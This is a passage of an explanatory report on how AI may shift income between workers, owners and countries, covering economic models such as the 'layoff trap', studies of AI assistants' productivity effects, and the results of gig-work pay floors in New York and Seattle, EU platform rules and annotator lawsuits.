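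The effects differ widely between occupations. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is 11.5% lower than it would have been, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Couriers and cleaners would gain, while call-centre staff, who hold office jobs, would lose. This would narrow some existing gaps between office and manual workers but widen the gap between workers and owners.

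I would not put much weight on the 34%. Korinek and colleagues assume that every worker in a group earns the same wage, and that anyone who changes group immediately earns the new group's wage, even if their experience no longer counts. Displaced workers have fared much worse than that in the past. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, though robotaxis already compete with drivers in several US cities.

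The paper makes a more hopeful argument about the period after 2030. If firms can always build more machines at the same cost, competition between owners pushes the return on capital back to its usual level, and the productivity gains go to wages. Owners do best while data centres and chips are scarce, so how long workers would have to wait for those gains depends on how quickly the economy can build more of both.

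Tabarrok's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) asks how much of GDP a government would have to transfer after ten years to keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Tabarrok assumes that the economy would have grown 2% a year with a labour share of 60%, and compares three views:

| View of AI | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
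| It replaces few tasks and saves little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| It also helps workers and creates new tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| It displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

He concludes that even very large displacement is manageable if growth is fast. The arithmetic is right, but somebody has to collect the 5.3% and pay it out. Without that transfer, workers in the last row would have about 19% less income than they would without AI. Tabarrok suggests replacing US payroll taxes with a consumption tax, plus transfers to people with no earnings. That would do nothing for an annotator in Nairobi, who is outside the US tax system. He also accepts that some occupations could suffer big losses while workers as a whole break even.

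In the first row, workers lose nearly 5% of their income and there's hardly any growth to compensate them with. Judging by the task model, this is the most worrying case, where AI is good enough to replace people but not good enough to make everyone else much richer.

The divide also depends on who owns shares in the firms that automate. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that earn wages and hold such shares, so someone who loses pay may get some of it back as a return on savings. Total consumption falls in Bayraktar's pessimistic scenario, which combines heavy displacement of low-skilled work, poor retraining and concentrated ownership. It rises with stronger productivity and broader ownership. He places the United States near the boundary between the two, based on current data on AI adoption, share ownership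 and household spending. But he chose the key parameters to produce contrasting cases, and the pessimistic one removes about 80% of paid low-skilled work at the level of automation that firms choose.

### The layoff trap

The Anthropic model leaves out one way that displacement could reinforce itself. Fortune (2026) notes that it measures what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper whose abstract the political newsletter Unpopular Front reproduces at length, is entirely about that problem. It argues that each firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing its workers but bears only a fraction of the resulting fall in spending, while its rivals bear the rest.

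In a hypothetical market shared by ten identical firms, each firm pays workers $100 a day for work that AI could do for $70.

1. A firm that replaces one worker saves $30 a day.
2. The worker finds other work at $70 a day, so she has lost $30. Workers spend 80% of their income on this industry's products, so she buys $24 less from it.
3. The ten firms share that loss equally, and the firm that replaced her loses only $2.40 of sales.
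4. It is therefore $27.60 better off. The other nine firms are $21.60 worse off between them.
5. Handing work to AI also costs something, and each further task is harder to hand over. Say the cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $60 a day for the hardest. The firm keeps automating until the next task would cost $27.60, which happens at 46% of its work.
6. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $24. They would stop when the next task cost $6, at 10% of their work.

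All ten firms make the same calculation, so each automates 46%. Each then ends up about $3.60 a day poorer per job than if none had automated. They would all gain from an agreement to automate less, but each would also gain by breaking it. In general, the excess automation is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where *N* is the number of firms, ℓ is the sales lost per automated task and *k* measures how fast the cost of handing over work rises. With one firm the excess is zero, because a monopolist bears the whole loss. It is also zero if displaced workers recover all their lost income, since ℓ is then zero. If those workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

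Evidence on job loss suggests that most displaced workers don't recover all their income, at least for some years. The other assumptions are weaker. Few people spend 80% of their income on the industry that employed them. If the worker in the example spent 5%, the lost sales would be $1.50 and the trap would nearly disappear for those ten firms. She would still cut her spending elsewhere, and layoffs in other industries would reduce the ten firms' sales, so a trap could exist for the economy as a whole.

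At that level, though, the $30 saved goes to shareholders, who spend or invest it, and the $70 goes to an AI company that has its own staff and suppliers. Demand falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers would have. That is plausible, because richer people save more, but central banks and governments can step in when spending drops. The model has no central bank. It also counts money rather than what money buys, so it understates the gain to consumers when AI makes goods cheaper. In an extension where owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products, excess automation falls but doesn't disappear.

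In the model, the remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that task causes other firms, which is $21.60 in the example. A universal basic income would support people but would not change the number of layoffs, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever any one firm does.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) start from the same loss of spending but reach a different conclusion about policy. In their model, local firms such as law practices already use AI and must choose whether to keep a team of specialists or replace much of it with AI. Keeping the team brings a higher margin on each sale, but the firm has to pay salaries even when business is slow, whereas it pays AI fees only when work comes in.

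Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees and has a payroll of $400,000. If it automates, it keeps 40 cents and its payroll falls to $250,000. At $1 million in sales, the firm earns $200,000 with its team and would earn $150,000 by automating. If layoffs at other firms cut its sales to $700,000, it earns $20,000 with its team and $30,000 by automating. Each firm therefore does best by doing what the others do, so it is stable for all of them to keep their teams and also stable for all of them to automate. Every firm earns much more when all keep their teams, but once all have automated, no firm can restore that outcome alone.

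A temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams would then be enough, without a permanent tax, because the better outcome sustains itself once firms reach it. Which of the two models is right depends on whether firms that have cut staff would want to rehire them if their customers had more money. Neither model has been tested against data, and so far displacement has probably been too small to cause the slump that either one describes.

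### The case that AI narrows the gap

The strongest evidence against a widening divide is that AI assistants have tended to help the weakest workers most. New customer support agents gained far more than experienced ones. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that weaker performers also gained most among professionals doing writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40%, raised the quality of their work and reduced the differences in their performance.

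The labour economist David Autor builds a broader argument on results like these in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). Computers made information easy to get, and he thinks that helped highly educated experts most, because they know how to act on it. AI could instead help people with some training make decisions that only doctors, lawyers or engineers make now. His example is the nurse practitioner, a US nurse with extra training who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. Better tools could create many more jobs like that, which would pay well without requiring a decade of education. Autor says AI makes this possible, but he doesn't forecast it.

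AI also makes expert help cheaper for the people who need it. In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health gave clinicians an AI tool that checked their decisions during patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. OpenAI helped to run the study, and patients didn't report clearly better health. Still, patients at a low-cost clinic benefited from a model that other Nairobi residents may have helped to train.

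AI assistants that help beginners most may still not narrow the divide overall, because they can only help beginners whom somebody hires. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, and AI may be part of the reason. AI also doesn't always help the weakest most. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) found no average effect from giving Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser. Businesses that had been doing well improved by 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those that had been doing badly got 8% to 10% worse. AI can supply the right answer to a customer's question, but a business owner has to judge which advice to follow.

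Easier access to expert work can also make it pay less. Autor and Neil Thompson examine this in *Expertise* (2025). As Korinek and colleagues summarise it, automating the inexpert parts of a job raises the pay of whoever still does it, while automating the expert parts lowers it. Driving a taxi used to require knowing a city's streets. Satellite navigation removed that requirement, which is partly why Uber could recruit so many drivers. People who could not have become taxi drivers gained a way to earn money, but existing drivers faced more competition, so whether the divide narrowed depends on which drivers one counts.

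Poor households may not keep the savings from cheaper services. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy where AI makes some things almost free while others, such as land, stay in fixed supply. If every household in an area saves $50 a month on tutoring and legal advice, some of that money will go into bidding up rents, so part of the tenants' gain will go to landlords. This wouldn't happen where it is easy to build more homes. Better medical advice is also worth having even if rents rise.

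### The division between countries

In the chain of companies behind an annotation project, each country gets the part that happens on its soil. Take again the outsourcing firm that receives $6 for an hour of labelling that is worth $20 to the developer, and suppose the firm is in Kenya:

1. The firm spends $5.50 on wages, rent and equipment, most of it in Kenya.
2. It makes a profit of 50 cents. At Kenya's 30% corporate tax rate, the government gets 15 cents, plus any income tax on the wages.
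3. The other $14 of value is the developer's, before its own costs. Whatever profit remains is taxable where the developer reports it, which is seldom Kenya.

Kenya therefore gets most of its benefit as wages, and the sums are small. The 1,108 people Sama made redundant in April 2026 would together have earned about $4 million a year at the entry-level pay recorded during the Nairobi trial. Mercor pays its contractors that much in a day. Sama's pay had probably risen since the trial, but not enough to change the comparison much. As developers spend more on experts and less on general labelling, annotation wages are likely to move towards richer countries, where more of the lawyers and doctors they want to hire live.

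The gains to owners are even more concentrated. Forbes reported in October 2025 that Mercor's three 22-year-old founders had become billionaires when investors valued the company at $10 billion. That valuation reflects expected profits that may never arrive, but the founders can sell some of their shares, while contractors have no shares to sell.

Exposure estimates suggest that poor countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk from AI, and a smaller share that could benefit. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. The ILO's index, updated in 2025, uses a narrower definition and gives 34% for high-income countries and 11% for low-income ones. Chatbots pose little threat to farmers or market traders, and offer them little benefit. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?*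 (2024), the ILO and the World Bank found that nearly half of the Latin American and Caribbean jobs that AI could make more productive could not benefit because workers lacked adequate digital access at work. The jobs at risk of automation were mostly in offices that already had this access, so the losses could come before the gains.

Growth forecasts also suggest that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. IMF researchers estimated in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that the growth gains in advanced economies could be more than twice those in low-income countries. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. It also estimated that AI could add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, so not every country outside the rich world will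 necessarily fall further behind.

The IMF paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020) models how automation could hurt poor countries that barely use it. Replacing a worker saves more where wages are high, so investors put their money into machines in rich countries instead of factories in poor ones. Cheap labour, the main thing poor countries have to sell, then loses value. Freelancers in Kenya and call-centre staff in the Philippines are directly exposed to this.

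A country can still lose income when its own firms automate the work. If an outsourcing firm in Manila replaces agents with an American model, money that its staff would have earned and spent in Manila goes to a company in California as fees. Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership of firms doesn't prevent the trap in their model, because the fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the effect on public services in a small country that rents its capital on the world market. In the model, automation shifts income from workers, who can't easily leave, to owners of capital, who may live anywhere. A government that relies on taxing wages would then find it harder to pay for schools and clinics, unless AI also makes those services cheaper to run.

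The AI developer Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls sharing the gains widely the central challenge, ahead of growth. That is easier to promise within one country, where a government can tax the winners, than across borders, where no government can tax the developers on behalf of the annotators.

### What data would decide it

Much of the disagreement about growth concerns the share of work that AI can profitably take over and how much it saves on each task. Multiplying these two numbers gives a rough forecast of the productivity gain. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula in 2024 and got very different answers. Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by about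 14%, for a gain of less than 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate was nearly that much every year. Researchers can measure both inputs using company accounts and time-use surveys, and the 2024 values are already old.

If statisticians could calculate the labour share separately for firms that adopt AI heavily and similar firms that don't, it would show who gets the gain. Researchers could then apply the task model's break-even test to real firms. For example, if adopters' labour share fell from 65% to 60%, they would check whether output per worker rose by more than 8.3%. Dividing gig workers' income more accurately between pay and the cost of their cars would make the answer more reliable.

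To test the layoff trap, researchers would need to track profits after mass layoffs. Ordinary models predict that firms make more money when they cut costs. If profits fell across an industry of many small competitors soon after most of them replaced staff with AI, and customers' lower incomes explained the fall, the result would be hard to explain without something like the trap. Customer support would be a good industry to study. Tracking displaced workers' incomes for several years would give the model's most important number, the fraction of lost pay that they recover.

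If Autor is right, people without elite degrees will take over expert tasks and earn more for it. Payroll records could confirm this for jobs such as nurse practitioner or paralegal, but only if they also show how many people hold those jobs, because higher pay for far fewer workers is not the outcome he hopes for. The biggest gap in the data on the divide between countries is in trade statistics, which don't list annotation exports or payments for AI models separately. If Kenya and the Philippines listed them separately, researchers could compare what each country earns from training AI with what it pays to use it.

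## What pay floors, employment status and bargaining have changed

Several governments have changed the rules on platform work while the work itself, and the software that assigns it, stayed much the same. These changes help show whether technology is the main cause of poor gig and annotation jobs, since if it were, new rules would do little for workers. The best evidence comes from New York City and Seattle, which set minimum pay rates for app drivers and couriers. For annotators, the evidence comes mostly from court cases and attempts to organise.

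### New York's floor for drivers

In February 2019 New York City introduced the first pay standard for app drivers in the United States. The standard aimed to give drivers the equivalent of the city's $15 minimum wage after expenses, counting the time they spend waiting. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, analysed 500 million trips and found that average gross pay rose from $28.27 an hour in June 2018 to $30.75 a year later, an increase of about 9%. Passengers' waits for a car fell by almost a fifth. Fares rose by 5.9%, but they also rose in Chicago, which had no pay standard, and the companies covered part of the cost by taking a smaller cut.

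Parrott and Reich had a stake in the result, since they had endorsed the plan in a 2018 assessment for the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2025). The pay figures compare drivers before and after the change but don't compare them with drivers in other cities, so some of the 9% may have other causes.

The standard also left the companies a way to reduce what they owed. The minimum for a trip depends on how much of their logged-in time drivers spend with a passenger. Suppose the city wants drivers to gross 30 cents for every minute they are logged in. If drivers carry passengers half the time, companies have to pay 60 cents per passenger minute. If the share rises to 60%, they have to pay only 50 cents. A company can raise the share by finding drivers more trips or by refusing to let idle drivers log in.

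Drivers have complained of lockouts by Uber and Lyft since New York City's pay floor began, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working*. In June 2025 the city limited lockouts and raised the pay rate, by 5% according to Gothamist. A simulation, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025), suggests why companies use lockouts. In the model, lockouts raise platforms' profits and the remaining drivers' earnings, but many other drivers lose their work and passengers get worse service.

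### New York's floor for couriers

New York City began enforcing a minimum rate for restaurant couriers in December 2023. Before tips, their average pay rose from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour by mid-2025, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. The minimum has since risen to $22.13.

Supporters and opponents of the floor largely agree that it raised earnings. Harger (2026), in *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup*, analysed the city's data for the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose members include the delivery apps. Couriers' earnings including tips rose from $13.40 an hour in early 2022 to $24.03 in mid-2025. The hours they spent logged in and waiting fell by 66%. Weekly deliveries grew by 30%, so the floor did not shrink the market. Average customer fees rose from $4.05 to $6.98 a delivery.

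Some of the rise in hourly pay may come from how the city counts hours. An hour that a courier spends with two apps open is recorded as two hours of work, which makes recorded hourly pay too low. If fewer couriers now run two apps at once, recorded hourly pay would rise without anyone earning more. This effect can't explain most of an increase this large.

The pay floor hurt people who could no longer get onto the apps. The apps began capping how many couriers could log in at once, and Uber Eats once reported a waiting list of more than 27,000. The number of couriers fell from about 87,000 in early 2022 to 59,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose again. James Parrott, in the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, compares 76,000 just before the floor with 70,000 at the end of 2025. These counts overstate the loss of workers if some couriers only dropped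 a second app, and Harger adds that stricter immigration enforcement may have contributed to the decline.

Parrott and Harger both describe work moving from couriers who worked occasionally to those who relied on it, and they disagree mostly about whether this was a loss. Parrott argues that the apps had signed up far more couriers than they needed, and that these couriers had to buy e-bikes for work that could never pay them decently. Harger worries about people who wanted a few hours of work around a job or children.

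Tips show most clearly how much couriers' pay depends on companies' choices. In the week the floor took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the option to tip from the checkout to a later screen. The average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week, and the city estimates that couriers had lost $554 million in tips by mid-2025. Tips held steady on rival apps that didn't change their screens. Since January 2026 the city has required the apps to offer a tip at checkout, which has returned $104 million to couriers, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery App Report* (2026).

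### Why Seattle's floor did less

Seattle's floor, which began in January 2024, applies to each delivery. A company had to pay 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that was more. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, tracked its effects with records from Gridwise, the app that drivers use to follow their earnings. They compared couriers who had worked mostly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, before and after the law. For couriers who had been doing more than about 20 deliveries a month, they found:

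1. Base pay per delivery rose by $4.09, from $4.87.
2. Tips fell by $1.51 per delivery, from $5.12.
3. With other payments included, total pay per delivery rose by $3.56, from $10.37, or about 34%.
4. The number of deliveries each courier made in a month fell by about 26%.
5. Since 1.34 × 0.74 is about 0.99, monthly earnings ended up where they had started.

Couriers made fewer deliveries, but the data show no clear fall in their hours. The average wait between orders on Uber Eats and Grubhub roughly doubled, from 6 or 7 minutes to 12 or 13, and couriers drove further between orders at their own expense.

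An and colleagues attribute this to free entry. Suppose a courier makes two deliveries an hour at $10 each, and a law raises the rate to $13.33. The job now pays better than other work open to the same people, so more of them log in. Each courier then gets fewer orders, and at one and a half deliveries an hour, earnings are back at $20. Within three months of Seattle's law, couriers who had joined after it were making most of the deliveries. Earlier research on Uber found the same thing when the company raised its own rates, which suggests that free entry matters more than whether a law or a company raises the rate.

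New York's apps had a reason to limit the number of couriers because idle couriers cost them money. Seattle's law doesn't require pay for waiting time, and it gives couriers a right of access to the platform, which makes a waiting list harder to operate. So a city seems to have to choose between letting anyone log in, with longer waits cancelling out a higher rate, and protecting hourly earnings by keeping some people out. Keeping people out makes gig work less useful as a stopgap, because someone who loses an office job may have to join a waiting list before they can start.

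The Seattle result also depends on how the apps responded. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to each order, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped customers from tipping at checkout. An and colleagues calculate that monthly earnings would have risen if tips had held. They can't tell whether the apps removed the tip option for business reasons or to turn drivers against the law. Their data cover about six months after the change and perhaps a tenth of drivers. About half of the deliveries made by their "Seattle" drivers were outside the city limits, so the averages understate the law's effect within the city.

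The city has better data but no comparison. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses records that the five largest companies had to hand over, covering 92,801 workers. It shows how a headline rate shrinks into effective hourly pay:

1. The average worker account received $274.68 a week in base pay for 11.48 hours online, or $23.93 an hour.
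2. Driving 101.5 miles cost about $69, which leaves $17.91 an hour.
3. Other costs, including taxes and insurance that an employer would normally pay, bring it down to $15.98.

Tips and bonuses added about $4. Even with these included, couriers earned a little less than Seattle's minimum wage for employees, which was $20.76 in 2025. Research from before the law put the figure without tips as low as $3.17, but it used a different method and a small sample, and tips then made up nearly half of earnings. Pay probably rose, but by less than the difference between the two figures. Pay for time online rose another 4.2% after inflation between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, so results from the first six months may not show the law's longer-term effect in Seattle either.

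### What employment status decides

Pay floors like these are needed because most app workers are legally self-employed. An employer has to pay the minimum wage, contribute to injury and unemployment insurance, and follow some procedure before dismissing anyone, but a platform owes a self-employed courier none of this unless a special law requires it. In Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026), a rider in Cyprus who earned €8 to €10 an hour before tax said that if he had an accident, "The company will not pay anything for me."

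The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, shifts the burden of proof in disputes over employment status. Normally, a courier who wants an employee's rights has to go to court and show that the platform directs the work, using records that the platform holds. Under the directive, if the facts point to direction and control, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove that the courier is self-employed. A freelancer who sets prices and picks clients can still be classed as self-employed. Each country applies its own definition of employment, so the same courier could be an employee in one state and not in another.

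The directive's limits on algorithmic management also apply to people who remain self-employed. Workers have the right to information about the automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A person, not software alone, must decide to close an account. These rules would have helped the riders in Delhi who had only a chatbot to argue with. They also cover online work, so an annotator in Vienna could use them if Austria passes a law to implement them.

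All but four of the 27 EU member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, based on coverage by Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken protections they already have. A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until there is a national law, so the roughly 43 million people who work through apps in the EU (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) mostly have the same rights as before. It will take years to find out whether the directive's presumption of employment raises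 pay.

### Annotators in court

Annotators in the United States have gone to court over the same question. In December 2024 and January 2025, former contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid them. In May 2025, annotators brought a similar case against its competitor Surge AI, partly over allegedly unpaid training. The federal Department of Labor dropped its own inquiry into Scale AI's pay practices that month, according to TechCrunch.

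California's law gives annotators a better argument for employee status than most workers have. It treats someone as an employee unless the company can show that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent trade of the same kind. A data-labelling company would struggle to show that labelling data is outside its usual business. California's voters exempted app drivers from this test in 2020, but the exemption doesn't mention annotators. If annotators won employee status, the minimum wage would apply to the hours they worked, which could include the training and some of the waiting they now do unpaid. The companies might respond as New York's delivery apps did and let fewer people work on their platforms.

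In Kenya the dispute is about which company is the employer. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in 2022, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In 2023 more than 180 moderators brought a second case after Sama gave up moderation and made them redundant. Meta replied that it didn't employ them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear both cases, but it didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law.

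The moderators' lawyers later filed medical reports diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of their clients. The reports show that many people at one workplace became seriously ill, but they can't be used to estimate how common the condition is among moderators in general, because the doctor examined people who were suing. Now that Sama is in liquidation, the moderators' chances of compensation probably depend on whether the courts also hold Meta responsible. A Nairobi judge provisionally did so in 2023, calling Meta the primary employer.

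### Bargaining with a firm that doesn't set the budget

Employment status affects bargaining as well as pay. US labour law protects employees who organise but not contractors, and self-employed people who agree on a common price can break competition law. Most platform annotators therefore can't form a union in the ordinary sense.

Employees of outsourcing firms can bargain, but the firm they bargain with often doesn't control the money. When staff at Covalen, an outsourcing firm that works for Meta in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026, their legal dispute was with Covalen, although the size of Meta's contract limits what Covalen can offer. The raters who won a raise for their work on Google's AI products had the same problem when Google ended its contract with their employer a year later.

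It is less clear why GlobalLogic dismissed its Google raters. Some had been organising over pay and conditions, and WIRED reported that two had filed complaints with the US labour board alleging that GlobalLogic dismissed them for speaking up. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment conditions. Many of the jobs may have been disappearing anyway, since GlobalLogic seemed to be automating the rating. If the labour board upheld the complaints, it could order remedies for those two people but could not make Google buy more rating work.

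Kenya's Data Labelers Association organises people across firms and platforms, so they can stay members when they lose their employer. This suits a trade where a contract can end in a week. But an association without a recognised employer to bargain with depends mostly on publicity and the courts.

### Whether retraining pays

Governments often prefer retraining to regulating bad jobs, because retraining promises to move people out of those jobs. The most relevant study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), compares trainees' earnings with those of similar people who got only job-search help. It covers 1.6 million spells of training under the main US federal programme for job seekers between 2012 and 2023.

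Training raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations, but by about 25% less than it did for people from less exposed ones. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training. If general training added $1,000 to someone's earnings, training for an AI-intensive job would add about $710.

This is an argument against sending every displaced clerk on an AI course. It's weaker evidence about what retraining can do now, because the gains came mostly from the most recent years in the data, when employers were short of workers and readier to hire people with new certificates. The comparison also can't account for every difference between people who sign up for months of training and people who don't. Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could earn more by moving to AI-intensive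 jobs. That is a large share for a group of mostly low-paid people, but still a minority of occupations.

### Whether higher standards drive the work away

The main objection to all these rules is that companies will move the work or automate it. There is little sign of companies moving work that is tied to a place. Meals ordered in New York have to be delivered there, and the city's couriers now deliver more of them. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021 as a law presuming couriers to be employees came in, but customers there kept ordering through other apps. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) finds that a change at Lyft that benefited drivers did not reduce the company's earnings, because more driving led more passengers to book. However, Lyft chose that change itself, and legal minimums might work less well, according to the study.

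Annotation work can move between countries, and some has. After the lawsuits in Nairobi, moderators for Meta were working at an outsourcing firm in Accra, Ghana, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian reported in 2025 that conditions were worse. Companies move work for many reasons, but this sequence fits the objection that legal pressure drives work elsewhere.

The closest thing to a test of a pay floor for online work is an experiment by John Horton, which An and colleagues summarise. An online freelance marketplace applied minimum hourly rates to randomly selected job postings. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and paid for fewer hours on each job, which largely offset the higher rate. Such a floor would help experienced annotators more than beginners. In monopsony theory, a moderate floor need not reduce the number of jobs, because buyers who were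 underpaying can afford to pay more. Horton's result suggests they may still buy fewer hours.

In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) found that increases in the US minimum wage reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. The effect should be strongest where a machine costs nearly as much as a person. For simple text labels, ChatGPT was already so much cheaper than Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 that neither halving their pay nor raising it by a fifth would have affected whether they kept those jobs. A pay floor matters more for harder images and for judgements that models still get wrong.

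The ILO's new platform work convention could become a common standard across countries, which would give companies less reason to move. Delegates approved it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to EPLO (2026), an intergovernmental body for public law. The convention's subjects include pay, health and safety, worker classification and algorithmic management (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). Governments still have to decide whether to ratify it, and a country that competes for annotation contracts has a reason to wait until its rivals have ratified it.
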